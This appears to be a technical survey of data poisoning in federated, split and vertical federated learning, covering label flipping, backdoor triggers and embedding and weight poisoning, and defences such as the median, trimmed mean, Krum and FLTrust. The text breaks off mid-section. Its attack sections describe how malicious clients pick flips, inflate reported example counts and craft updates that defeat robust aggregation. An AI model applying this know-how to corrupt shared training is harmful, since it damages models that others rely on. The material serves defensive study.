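# Defences against data poisoning in federated learning, including checks of embeddings against labels

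## What the server can see in federated training

In federated learning, several parties train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The parties, or clients, may be phones, hospitals or companies. A central server coordinates them and combines what they send. Because the raw data stay with the clients, the server cannot check whether a scan labelled "benign" shows a benign tumour. A dishonest client can therefore train on false labels unobserved, and any defence has to work with what the clients send instead of the data. What they send depends on how the parties organise the training. Four common arrangements are federated averaging, split learning, split federated learning and vertical federated learning.

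All four usually train neural networks. A neural network passes an input through a series of layers, each of which transforms the numbers it receives using adjustable weights, and the last layer outputs a score for every class. To train the network, a computer runs an example forward through the layers and compares the scores with the example's label to calculate the loss, a number that grows with the error. The computer then works backwards through the layers to find the gradient, which is how much the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The label is used only to calculate the loss, so whoever calculates the loss needs the labels.

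### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave federated learning its name and its standard algorithm, federated averaging. They had phones in mind: a keyboard that predicts the next word learns best from what people really type, and that includes passwords and private messages. Training runs in rounds. At the start of round $t$ the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current weights, $w_t$. Each chosen client $k$ trains this copy on its own examples, often for several passes, and returns the resulting weights, $w_{t+1}^k$. The server then takes an average in which each client counts in proportion to its number of examples:

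$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of examples at client $k$, and $n$ is the total across the clients in the round. A client can instead send its model update, which is the weights it ends with minus the weights it received. The server then adds the weighted average of the updates to $w_t$ and gets the same model.

Three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples might each start with a model weight of 0.50 and return 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70 after local training. The server averages these values in proportion to the clients' example counts, so the new weight is 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.60. If the third client trained on false labels and returned 0.10 instead, the average would fall to 0.24. The server would receive 0.60, 0.40 and 0.10, and three such values for every other weight in the model, but no labels or images. The smaller of the two digit-reading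 networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments has 199,210 weights. The server also cannot count a client's examples, so a client that overstates its reported count, $n_k$, gains influence over the average.

An honest client with unusual data could have sent the outlying value, 0.10. Let $F_k(w)$ be the average loss on client $k$'s examples and $f(w)$ the average loss on all clients' examples. If the examples were dealt out to clients at random, $F_k$ would equal $f$ in expectation. When they aren't distributed this way, the data are non-IID (not "independent and identically distributed"), and McMahan and colleagues note that $F_k$ may then be an arbitrarily bad approximation to $f$. Data on phones are normally non-IID, because each phone holds one person's photographs and messages. Experimenters imitate this by dividing a public dataset unevenly among clients. *From Data Heterogeneity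 to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a common and extreme version in which each client gets only two of the ten digits in MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. An honest client that holds only 3s and 8s will then send an update unlike any other client's.

In some deployments the server sees even less. It can average updates without knowing who sent them, and McMahan and colleagues suggested that clients could send them through an anonymising network such as Tor. Many systems also use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) therefore says that a server can inspect individual updates only where secure aggregation is absent. Because these privacy measures limit inspection, a defender should find out early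 which of the two the system's designers chose.

### Dividing the model between client and server

In federated averaging, every client has to run the whole network. In split learning, the client runs only the first few layers, up to the "cut layer", and the server runs the rest. The client sends the server the output of the cut layer, a vector of numbers that represents the input. This vector is an embedding, though papers on split learning call it "smashed data". *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) proposed several versions for hospitals and reported that, with 100 clients and a standard image network, each client needed about 0.15 trillion operations, compared with 29.4 trillion in federated learning.

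The versions of split learning differ in whether the client shares its labels with the server. In the simplest version, the client sends each embedding with its label. The server runs its layers, calculates the loss, updates its own weights and sends back the gradient at the cut layer, which the client uses to update its first layers. In the other version, the client keeps its labels, which may record a diagnosis. The client runs the first layers, the server runs the middle ones, and the client runs the last ones and calculates the loss. Vepakomma and colleagues call this arrangement U-shaped because the data return to the client. In *Focusing on Pinocchio's Nose*, Fu, Ma and colleagues (2023) call the two versions label-sharing and label-protected split learning. In the label-protected version, the server receives embeddings from the client's first layers and gradients from its last layers,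 but no labels.

In the original split learning scheme, clients train one at a time, each passing its trained layers to the next, while the rest sit idle. Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues (2020) introduced split federated learning in *SplitFed*, where the clients train in parallel.

1. Every client runs its first layers on a batch of its own examples and sends the embeddings and the true labels to a main server.
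2. The main server runs the remaining layers on each client's embeddings, calculates the loss and returns to each client the gradient for its embeddings.
3. Each client updates its first layers and sends them to a second machine, the fed server.
4. The fed server combines the clients' layers by federated averaging and sends the result back to all of them.

Thapa and colleagues designed split federated learning so that the main server receives embeddings and labels but not client-side weights, while the fed server receives those weights but not the embeddings. A defender who wants to examine embeddings therefore has to work at the main server. In a U-shaped variant, the labels stay with the clients, so the term "split federated learning" alone does not specify what the server receives.

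So far each client has held complete examples, such as all the records of its own patients. In vertical federated learning, the parties hold different facts about the same people. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer that works with a maker of wearable devices and a healthcare centre to predict the risk of insuring someone. The parties first match their records with a cryptographic protocol that protects the records they do not have in common. The insurer then names a batch of people, and each partner runs its own small model on its data about them and sends the embeddings to the insurer. The insurer joins these end to end, feeds them to a classifier, calculates the loss with its own labels and returns to each partner the gradient for that partner's embeddings. Researchers call the insurer the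 active party and the partners passive parties. According to the *Survey of Privacy Threats and Countermeasures in Federated Learning* (2024), only one client in the standard protocol holds labels, and it acts as the server. *A Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Horizontally Partitioned Labels* (2021) covers an exception, in which several active parties each hold some of the labels and none can train the classifier alone.

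| Arrangement | Who holds the features | Who holds the labels | What reaches the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | Each client, for its own examples | Each client, for its own examples | Model updates and example counts |
| Split learning, labels sent | Each client, for its own examples | Each client, which passes them on | Embeddings and labels |
| Split learning, labels withheld | Each client, for its own examples | Each client, which keeps them | Embeddings, and gradients from the client's last layers |
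| Split federated learning, labels sent | Each client, for its own examples | Each client, which passes them on | Main server: embeddings and labels. Fed server: client-side layers |
| Vertical federated learning | Each party, for different features of the same people or items | Usually the active party alone, which acts as the server | Embeddings; the labels are already there |

### Why embeddings of one class lie close together

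An embedding's position relative to other embeddings carries information because of how a network classifies, even though a person cannot interpret the embedding by looking at it. The last layer holds one weight vector $w_c$ and one constant $b_c$ for each class $c$. It takes the embedding $h$ from the earlier layers, gives each class the score $\langle w_c, h\rangle + b_c$, and chooses the class with the highest score. To classify every cat correctly, the network must place all cat embeddings in the region where the cat score is highest. Training then continues to lower the loss by widening the gap between the correct score and the others, which draws the cat embeddings closer together.

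Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured how far this goes. They trained networks of three designs on seven image datasets, well past the epoch at which the networks stopped making mistakes on their training images. The spread within each class shrank towards zero, so that the embeddings at the last layer gathered at their class mean $\mu_c$. In the limit the network's decision became the same as picking the nearest mean:

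$$\arg\max_c \big(\langle w_c, h\rangle + b_c\big) \;\to\; \arg\min_c \lVert h - \mu_c \rVert$$

Papyan and colleagues found this in the last layer, at the end of training, with equal numbers of examples in every class. A server in split learning receives embeddings from the start of training, and from a cut layer that is usually much nearer the input. Checking a label may therefore not be as simple as testing whether the embedding is closer to the mean of its claimed class than to any other class mean.

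How tightly the embeddings cluster by class depends a good deal on how many layers they have passed through. In *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) studied networks without the usual non-linear steps. Under assumptions about the inputs and the trained weights, they proved that the spread within classes, relative to the distance between them, shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each layer. Their measure of how far the class means point in different directions grows by a roughly constant amount per layer. Ordinary networks showed a similar pattern in their experiments. A cut after two layers therefore gives the server looser clusters than a cut after ten. On harder data, the early layers may not improve class separation. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports that images such as those in CIFAR-10,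 a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, first go through "preparatory" transformations that leave the separation unchanged or temporarily worsen it.

How well embeddings group by class also depends on the stage of training and the dataset. In vertical federated learning, Zhao and colleagues found that embeddings gave no useful grouping by class until the party's model had begun to extract useful features. Nguyen and colleagues rate MNIST as low in variation within classes and high in separation between them, and CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of photographs, as the reverse. MNIST is therefore an easier test for checks that compare embeddings with labels.

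### Poisoning, attackers and measures of damage

In a poisoning attack, a participant deliberately corrupts training. Raj P V and colleagues separate data poisoning, in which the attacker alters the examples or labels it trains on, from model poisoning, in which it manipulates the training process or the update directly. The simplest kind of data poisoning is label flipping, in which a client changes the labels in its own data. In *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025) consider split learning vulnerable to both kinds of poisoning because it has no robust way to verify that a client has trained honestly.

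Attackers have different aims. One, such as a competitor, may want to lower the model's overall accuracy. Another wants the model to confuse chosen classes, for example to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and prefers to leave its other predictions intact so that nobody investigates. A third plants a backdoor, which trains the model to assign any input containing a chosen trigger, such as a small sticker or a fixed pattern in an embedding, to the attacker's class and to behave normally on all other inputs. Vertical federated learning is particularly vulnerable to backdoors because the passive parties supply embeddings both during training and when the finished model is in use, so a malicious party can insert the trigger whenever it likes.

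An attacker's knowledge matters as much as its goal. In the strict sense, a black-box attacker cannot see the server's part of the model, the other clients' data or the defence. Papers use the term more loosely, often for any attacker with limited knowledge, so readers have to check what each paper assumes the attacker can access. In federated averaging, no client meets the strict definition, because the server sends the complete model to every chosen client in each round. Split learning, by contrast, hides the server's layers from clients.

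The attack success rate, one of two measures that recur in the results, is the share of targeted test inputs that the trained model assigns to the attacker's class. If the model assigns 850 of 1,000 images with the trigger to that class, the rate is 85%. High published rates can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks on vertical federated learning with near-perfect published rates succeeded too rarely on realistic datasets to matter in practice. Success also dropped sharply when the attacker did not know what the classes stood for.

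Poisoning impact is the accuracy without an attack minus the accuracy under attack, with the same defence in place both times. Suppose a model reaches 93% with no defence and no attack, 91% with a defence and no attack, and 84% with the defence under attack. The poisoning impact is 7 percentage points, the difference between 91% and 84%. Comparing 84% with 93% would wrongly attribute to the attack the 2 points lost to the defence. Poisoning impact and attack success rate are both needed, since a well-made backdoor can have a success rate near 100% and a poisoning impact near zero.

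A server can test embeddings against labels only if it receives or holds both. Suppose that cat embeddings centre on the point (4, 1) and dog embeddings on (1, 4), and that a client submits (3.8, 1.3), which lies about 0.4 from the cat centre and 3.9 from the dog centre. If the client also sends the label "dog", the server can tell that something is wrong. Without a label, the embedding looks to the server like that of an ordinary cat, and the client can then train its own last layers of the model to classify it as a dog. In federated averaging, the server does not receive the embedding either.

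## How clients poison training by changing labels

A client can corrupt the model without modifying any software by flipping the labels in its own data and then training as the server asked. Label flipping is a form of label replacement, which is any attack that makes a model learn an example under the wrong label. The passive parties in vertical federated learning usually hold no labels to flip, so an attacker among them has to swap gradients instead.

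### Swaps and shifts

A malicious client usually relabels all its examples of one class, the source, as another class, the target. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) describes clients that relabel all their airplane images as birds and leave the rest of their data unchanged. The attacker wants the finished model to mistake airplanes for birds but classify everything else normally.

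A client can also shift all its labels by the same amount. If the $C$ classes have the numbers 0 to $C-1$, the false label $y'$ for an example with true label $y$ is

$$y' = (y + k) \bmod C$$

where $k$ is a whole number from 1 to $C-1$. With ten digits and $k = 1$, a 3 becomes a 4 and a 9 wraps round to 0. Every label the client trains on is then false, so a shift attacks all classes at once. It is also more likely than a swap to show up in the model's overall accuracy.

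When clients send their labels to the server, counting the labels can expose a swap but not a shift of balanced data. A client with 100 images of each digit that relabels its 1s as 7s will report no labels of 1 and 200 of 7. After a shift, the same client still reports 100 of each digit. Even a missing class is weak evidence of a swap when honest clients often lack whole classes.

Tolpegin and colleagues point out that a non-expert can flip labels without knowing the network's design, the loss or the other clients' data. The attacker only has to change the labels, because ordinary training computes the gradient that makes a false label more likely exactly as it would for a true one. In split learning where clients send their labels to the server, the server computes this gradient. Hiding the server's layers therefore does not prevent label flipping, even by a black-box attacker in the strict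 sense.

Attackers can increase the effect by choosing the target class carefully, and they need only their own data to do so. *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (Ismail and Shukla, 2023) proposes an attack in which the client measures the distances between its examples of the source class and its other examples, then uses those distances to choose the target. According to *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023), such attacks are based on the reasoning that a model learns to confuse two classes more easily if their features are already close together.

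### When false labels outnumber true ones

Honest clients usually hold examples of the source class too, and their true labels pull the model the other way. A simplified case shows which side wins. Suppose that many examples, spread over all the clients, have exactly the same embedding. The remaining layers then have to give all of them the same prediction. Let $q_c$ be the share of these examples that carry the label $c$, and let $p_c$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $c$. The standard loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label. Averaged over the pooled examples, it is

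$$L = -\sum_c q_c \log p_c$$

With only two labels in play, a share $f$ of them false, and $p$ as the probability of the true class, this becomes

$$L(p) = -(1-f)\log p - f \log(1-p)$$

The slope of this curve is $-(1-f)/p + f/(1-p)$, which is zero when $p = 1-f$, so the loss is lowest when the model predicts the label shares. The same holds for any number of classes, where the best $p_c$ is $q_c$.

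Suppose malicious clients relabel 300 of 1,000 cat images as dogs, and all 1,000 images have the same embedding. The average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.7. A model that gave "cat" a probability of 0.9 would have a higher average loss, 0.76, because its loss on each of the 300 false labels would be large. The poisoning makes the model less confident, but it still classifies all 1,000 images correctly because "cat" remains the most probable class. If the malicious clients relabel 600 images instead, "dog" gets a probability of 0.6 and the model misclassifies every image. The attack success rate jumps from 0% to 100% when the share of false labels passes one half.

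The one-half mark applies when all the false labels name the same class. If the attackers relabelled 600 of 1,000 cat images at random among nine other classes, each of those classes would get about 67 false labels, and "cat" would remain the most common label with 400. Random flips overturn the decision only when they reach 90% of the images. Malicious clients that coordinate on a shared target or a shared shift therefore need to change far fewer labels.

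The result of this calculation depends on the malicious clients' combined share of the source class, not on the number of malicious clients.

### A test with a frozen network

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2026 that comes close to these conditions. It uses federated learning only to adjust the last layer of an already trained image network, which is a common way to adapt a model to private data. Perifanis and Pavlidis first trained the network centrally on 40,000 drawings from *Quick, Draw!*, a public collection of sketches, until it correctly classified 97.5% of test drawings across ten classes. They then froze every layer except the last. Because the frozen layers, or backbone, don't change, a given drawing always gets the same embedding during federated training, and the clients can change only 12,810 of the network's 970,762 weights.

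Ten clients trained this last layer for 50 rounds with federated averaging and no defence. Their data were non-IID. Each client held between 1,015 and 1,890 drawings, and some had only 20 of a given class. The malicious clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. Perifanis and Pavlidis drew a new set of malicious clients for each run, so runs with more attackers did not always have more false labels.

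| Malicious clients | Circle drawings relabelled | Circles classified as donuts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% | 97.62% |
| 1 of 10 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.64% |
| 5 of 10 | 21.4% | 0.6% | 97.68% |
| 3 of 10 | 64.3% | 12.6% | 96.48% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 87.92% |

When five clients with half of all the training data were malicious, the model classified 3 of the 500 test circles (0.6%) as donuts, the same as without an attack, because those clients happened to hold only 296 of the 1,381 training circles. Three malicious clients that held 888 circles raised the rate to 12.6%. Perifanis and Pavlidis explain that averaging approximately minimises the loss over all clients' data, which favours classifying circles as donuts only when most circles carry that label.

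However, the experiment fell far short of the 100% rate that the idealised calculation would have predicted at 64.3%. Training may not have finished, since the rate was still rising slowly after 50 rounds, from 11.8% at round 40. The test circles were also unlike the relabelled ones. Perifanis and Pavlidis gave the clients the drawings that the original model found hardest and tested on ordinary ones, 403 of which the network had already seen during central training. Relabelling odd-looking circles as "donut" may have little effect on how the model classifies neat ones. They ran each setting only once, so small differences between the rows mean nothing, but the gap between 0.6% and 97.8% is far too large to be chance.

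The same clients had more success with a backdoor. They added a small white pattern to a fifth of their training drawings, chosen from those that weren't donuts, and labelled these "donut". Five malicious clients had achieved nothing by flipping labels, but with the backdoor they caused the model to classify 31.3% of the test drawings with the pattern as donuts, while overall accuracy fell by only about half a point. No honest client holds a drawing with the pattern and a true label, so honest training data doesn't directly counter the false labels. Ensuring that honest clients hold most of every class is therefore enough to defend against simple label flipping in this setting, but not against backdoors.

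### Where the majority rule fails

The pooled calculation treats federated training as if one computer held all the data. This is exact if every client takes a single plain gradient step from the same weights, because the weighted average of their updates then equals the step that one computer would take on the pooled data. But clients normally take many steps before they report back. Each client moves towards the weights that best fit its own data, and the average of the weights they reach may not be the best fit for the pooled data.

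The server also averages updates only from the clients it has picked for the round. In Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, it picked 5 of 50. If 20 of the 50 are malicious, they make up a majority of the five in about 31% of rounds. Tolpegin and colleagues found that a model can recover if poisoning stops early in training, and that attackers do the most damage when they take part often and in the later rounds.

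Malicious clients can also give false labels more weight by overstating how many examples they hold. Suppose that they hold 400 of 1,000 cat images and relabel them all. If they report twice as many examples as they have, the server gives their updates double weight. The false labels then count roughly as much as 800 images against 600 correctly labelled ones, which raises their share of the total weight from 40% to 57%.

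Finally, real classes overlap. Where 60 dogs and 40 cats share an embedding, an honest model answers "dog". An attacker who relabels just over 10 of the 60 dogs makes "cat" the more common label there. In general, with $D$ dogs and $K$ cats at the same embedding and $D$ larger than $K$, the decision turns when the attacker relabels more than a share

$$f = \frac{D-K}{2D}$$

of the dogs. This is one half when there are no cats, and close to zero when the two are nearly equal in number.

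Tolpegin and colleagues showed that changing labels can do harm even when far fewer than half of the clients are malicious. They trained whole networks from scratch for 200 rounds and averaged most results over ten runs. They distributed the images among clients at random, so 40% of the clients held about 40% of every class. They measured recall, the share of a class's test images that the model classifies correctly. The table gives the drop in recall, in percentage points, for dogs relabelled as cats in CIFAR-10 and for trousers relabelled as dresses in Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of clothing.

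| Malicious clients | Dogs relabelled as cats | Trousers relabelled as dresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 0.12 |
| 4% | 3.21 | 0.42 |
| 10% | 7.92 | 2.27 |
| 20% | 25.4 | 2.41 |
| 30% | 49.5 | 40.3 |
| 40% | 69.2 | 45.4 |

The model recognised about 69% of the dogs without poisoning, but none when 40% of clients were malicious. Its overall accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%. A server operator who monitored only overall accuracy might attribute this drop to unusual data or an unlucky run.

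Overlap between the classes doesn't explain this. An unpoisoned model mistook 200 dogs for cats and only 16 airplanes for birds, but when 40% of clients were malicious, recall fell by 73 points for airplanes, slightly more than for dogs. Tolpegin and colleagues found no clear link between how often a model already confused two classes and how well swapping their labels worked. This counts against the survey's reasoning about neighbouring classes. More likely causes are the random choice of clients in each round and the training of every layer. Because every layer was trained, clients with false labels could alter the embeddings, which the frozen network prevented.

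A limit of 50% false labels in a class is therefore a poor safeguard. False labels on 64% of a class had a modest effect with a frozen network, but 40% was enough to erase a class in networks trained from scratch.

### Damage from a few well-chosen flips

The malicious clients described so far flip labels by a fixed rule, but an attacker that can see the model can choose the flips that do the most damage to it. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines how much damage such an attacker can do if it may change only labels, and only a limited number of them.

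They used logistic regression, a model with a single layer that multiplies each input feature by a weight and converts the total into a probability. With weights $\alpha$, features $x$ and a label $y$ of 0 or 1, one example contributes the gradient

$$(\sigma(\alpha^\top x) - y)\,x$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns the total into a probability. Changing the label from 0 to 1 changes this by exactly $-x$. The attacker can't invent an arbitrary gradient, as it could if it edited its model update directly. It can only add or subtract the feature vectors of examples it controls, so it looks for those whose flips push training furthest from the honest direction. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that a simple greedy choice is the best possible at each step, though not necessarily over a whole training run.

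They measured the attacker's budget as the product of two shares: the share of all examples it controls and the share of those whose labels it flips. An attacker that supplies 20% of the examples and flips a quarter of them has a budget of 5%. In tasks with two classes, a budget of 0.1% lowered accuracy by about 6%, and budgets of up to 25% reduced the model to random guessing. With ten classes, a budget of 5% lowered accuracy by between 10% and 19%. For the same budget, an attacker did more harm by controlling many examples and flipping few than by controlling few and flipping most, because it had more vectors to choose from. This makes detection harder for a server that judges clients one by one, since the more harmful client has mostly true labels.

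These figures seem to conflict with the result for the frozen network, where five clients relabelled 296 of 12,310 training drawings, or 2.4%, with no effect. But the attackers had very different powers. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi's attacker sees the current weights and all the other clients' data. Before each pass through the data, the true labels are restored and it chooses again which ones to flip. The malicious clients in *Federated Art Chase* edited their labels once, with none of this knowledge. The pooled calculation also assumes that a model can set its prediction for each embedding separately. But a single layer uses the same weights for every input, so false labels on a few extreme examples can change its decisions about many others.

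Real clients fall between the two. In federated averaging, a client receives the whole model and could make a new choice of labels to flip in each round, but it would have to guess the other clients' data. A client in split learning sees neither the other clients' data nor the server's layers. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi worked with raw pixels and plain averaging, and they leave open how well the attack would work on deep networks or against servers that combine updates more robustly. They note that the last layer of a deep network is a logistic regression on the embeddings, so the same way of choosing flips applies to that layer one step at a time.

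### How many clients an attacker could control

Tolpegin and colleagues ran experiments with up to half the clients malicious, which set a pattern for later work. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2022) objected that research on poisoning had assumed far larger shares of malicious clients than an attacker could plausibly control in a production system. To control 10% of the clients of a keyboard app on ten million phones, an attacker would have to compromise a million phones. Their objection is weaker where the clients are institutions, since one hospital in a group of ten is 10% of the clients.

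The later experiments suggest that the threat depends on how much of a class the malicious clients hold, rather than on their share of all clients. A few clients that hold most of a rare class can make the model mislabel it, as the three with most of the circles began to do, while half the clients may be harmless if they hold little of it. A hospital that specialises in one disease may hold most of the examples of that disease. It is therefore more useful for a defender to know how much of each class comes from the few clients that supply the most. A server that receives labels can calculate this, though only from the labels that clients choose to send. In federated averaging, the server has to rely on what the clients report.

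The figures for split federated learning are less well sourced. Shabbir and colleagues' survey of attacks on split learning reports that class recall on CIFAR-10 fell by 12.58% with 10% malicious clients and by up to 47.31% with 50%. It credits both figures to *Data Poisoning Attack by Label Flipping on SplitFed Learning* (Gajbhiye, Singh and Gupta, 2023). That paper's abstract gives neither figure and mentions only a "drastic drop" in accuracy with 10% malicious clients, so readers should check both against the paper's results before relying on them. The losses are of the same order as those Tolpegin and colleagues report, but differences in the network or the pair of classes could easily explain the gap between the two sets of results, so they don't show whether split federated learning is safer than federated averaging.

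Gajbhiye and colleagues also compared two variants of split federated learning. In one, the main server trains a separate copy of its layers for each client and then averages the copies. In the other, it trains a single copy on each client's embeddings in turn. The variant with averaging withstood targeted flips better in most cases. Untargeted flips, which aim at no particular class, reduced overall accuracy more than targeted ones, and Shabbir and colleagues report the same from Ismail and Shukla's tests on handwritten digits and heartbeat recordings. This is expected because untargeted flips damage many classes, while targeted flips damage mainly one. The digit results need some caution, because Nguyen and colleagues describe MNIST as highly sensitive to clients with false labels.

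### Poisoning without false labels

Three related attacks can leave every label true. They differ in what the client alters and therefore in what reaches the server.

| Attack | What the client alters | What reaches the server in federated averaging | What reaches the main server in split federated learning, labels sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Labels | An update trained on false labels | Ordinary embeddings with false labels |
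| Clean-label poisoning | Inputs | An update trained on altered inputs | Embeddings of altered inputs, with true labels |
| Embedding poisoning | Embeddings, before it sends them | Not possible: clients send no embeddings | Altered embeddings, with true or false labels |
| Weight poisoning | Its own weights or its model update | An altered update | Embeddings from altered layers; the layers themselves go to the fed server |

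In clean-label poisoning, the client alters its inputs but keeps their true labels. A person looking at an altered photograph of a cat would still agree with the label "cat". The server never receives the photograph, so to the server the attack can look like label flipping. If cat embeddings centre on (4, 1) and dog embeddings on (1, 4), as before, the altered photograph might produce the embedding (2.2, 2.9), which is 1.6 from the dog centre and 2.6 from the cat centre. A server that compares the embedding with the label would find an embedding that probably looks like a dog's but is labelled "cat". A smaller alteration would keep the embedding among the cats, and the server would not detect it this way.

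In embedding poisoning, the client leaves the input unchanged and runs its layers as usual, then alters the resulting vector before sending it, for instance by adding a fixed pattern that will later serve as a backdoor trigger. Shabbir and colleagues describe changes small enough to escape detection that still teach the server's layers an unintended rule. The client can send any vector it likes, including one that no photograph would produce.

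In weight poisoning, the client manipulates its gradients or weights directly. *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022) notes that a model with more weights gives the attacker more room to hide such a change. By that reasoning, a client in split federated learning has less room to hide it than a client in federated averaging, because it holds only the first few layers.

Label flipping in split federated learning can turn into weight poisoning by itself. When a client sends a cat's embedding with the label "dog", the main server returns a gradient for making the embedding more like a dog's. The client uses this gradient to update its first layers, which after enough steps may place the cat at (1.2, 3.7), close to the dog centre. The embedding then fits its false label, so the main server can't detect the flip by comparing the two. The damage is now in the client's layers, which the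 fed server averages with those of the other clients. A flipped label therefore becomes harder for the main server to detect the longer the client has trained on it since last receiving the shared layers.

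## Defences that use only the model updates

In ordinary federated averaging, the server has only the clients' model updates to go by, so it has to detect false labels by their effect on the weights. Some defences replace the average with a calculation that a few extreme updates can't move far. Others examine the part of the update that label flipping changes most, or test how each client's model behaves. The main argument for these defences is privacy, since most need nothing from clients beyond the updates they already send, and a server that never receives embeddings or labels can't leak them. But the server has to see each update separately, which secure aggregation prevents.

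### Four ways to combine updates

Suppose five clients take part in a round and count equally, and the model has only two weights. Clients A, B and C hold similar data. D is honest but has unusual data, and E is malicious.

| Client | Change to the first weight | Change to the second weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| B | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| D (honest, unusual data) | 2.0 | −0.4 |
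| E (malicious) | −5.0 | −4.0 |

The four honest updates average (1.25, 0.68). With E included, the average is (0.00, −0.26), so a single client has stopped the first weight from moving and reversed the direction of the second. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) describes three older rules that limit this kind of damage: the median, the trimmed mean and Krum. Researchers call such rules Byzantine-robust because they are meant to tolerate participants who send arbitrary values.

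The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each weight separately. Here it gives (1.0, 0.9), and the result would be the same if E had sent −500 instead of −5. The rule assumes that more than half of the clients are honest and that their values lie close together. When honest values are spread out, the median ignores what only a minority of clients have learned, such as D's −0.4. This can harm a model even when nobody attacks it. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, gave each of 100 clients images of a single digit. With no attackers, accuracy on 7s varied about nine times as much during training, relative to its mean, under the median as under plain averaging.

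The trimmed mean also works on one weight at a time. The server discards the $c$ largest and $c$ smallest values and averages the rest, so it needs an upper limit on the number of malicious clients to choose $c$. With $c = 1$, the example gives (1.0, 0.5). Discarding E's value doesn't remove E's influence. Without E, the server would have discarded D's −0.4 as the smallest value for the second weight, and the result would have been 0.95. With E, the server discards E's value instead, and D's value pulls the average down to 0.5.

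An attacker who knows the rule can exploit this leeway on every weight at once. In the "Trim attack", malicious clients send updates crafted to push the trimmed mean or the median as far as possible from its value without the attack. Fang and colleagues found that when 20% of clients used it on CIFAR-10, the model's error rate on test images rose from 25% to 79% with the trimmed mean and from 25% to 84% with the median.

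Krum compares whole updates. Assuming $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours and uses the update with the lowest total as the new global update. With five clients and one attacker, each total covers two neighbours. The totals are 0.21 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.30 for C, 5.73 for D and about 120 for E, so the server uses A's update, (1.0, 1.2), and discards the other four.

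Krum relies on honest updates forming a tight group that an attacker can't get inside. If E sent (0.9, 0.9) instead, it would score 0.11, the lowest of the five, and the server would use only E's update. This would do little harm in one round, but E could push in the same direction every round, and a real model has thousands of weights it could change. Fang and colleagues tested an attack designed to make Krum choose a malicious update, and the error on MNIST rose from 10% to 90%. Even without an attack, Krum's error was twice that of plain averaging, probably because Krum uses only one client's update per round.

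FLTrust, which dates from 2021, gives the server its own evidence. The server trains on a small clean dataset to get a reference update, $g_0$, and weights each client's update $g_i$ by how closely it points in the same direction:

$$t_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert g_0\rVert}\right)$$

The server also rescales every update to the length of $g_0$ before averaging, so a client gains nothing by sending a huge one. If the reference $g_0$ is (1.0, 1.0), then A, B and C get weights of almost 1, D gets 0.55, and E gets 0 because it points the other way. The weighted average is (1.04, 0.81).

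This depends on the server's data resembling the clients' data. If the server had nothing like D's examples and its reference were (0, 1), D would get a weight of 0 and the model would learn nothing from it. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that FLTrust wrongly classified between 11% and 25% of clients as attackers on five datasets when every client was honest. Fang and colleagues add that a server can rarely know how its clients' data are distributed, and that holding a sample of such data may defeat the purpose of federated learning.

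### Where a flipped label shows

These four rules treat all weights alike, but a flipped label leaves its clearest mark on a few of them, in the last layer. For an example with embedding $h$, the gradient for that layer's weights for class $c$ has the same form as in logistic regression:

$$(p_c - y_c)\,h$$

where $p_c$ is again the model's probability for class $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 for the class on the label and 0 for all others. Suppose that a model looks at a cat and gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, "dog" 0.2 and "horse" 0.1. The table shows the factor that multiplies $h$ for each class.

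| Class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Dog | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Horse | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The false label reverses the gradient for the cat and dog weights and leaves the gradient for the horse weights unchanged. As the model gets better at recognising horses, the gradient for that class shrinks for all clients. Honest and malicious clients keep pulling the cat and dog weights in opposite directions, so those gradients stay large.

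The signal is weaker in the earlier layers because the gradient there mixes the errors of all classes, and because those layers mostly extract features that many classes share. To measure the difference, Jebreel and colleagues had one client train a network with about 11 million weights twice on its CIFAR-10 images, first with true labels and then with its cats relabelled as dogs, and compared the two updates.

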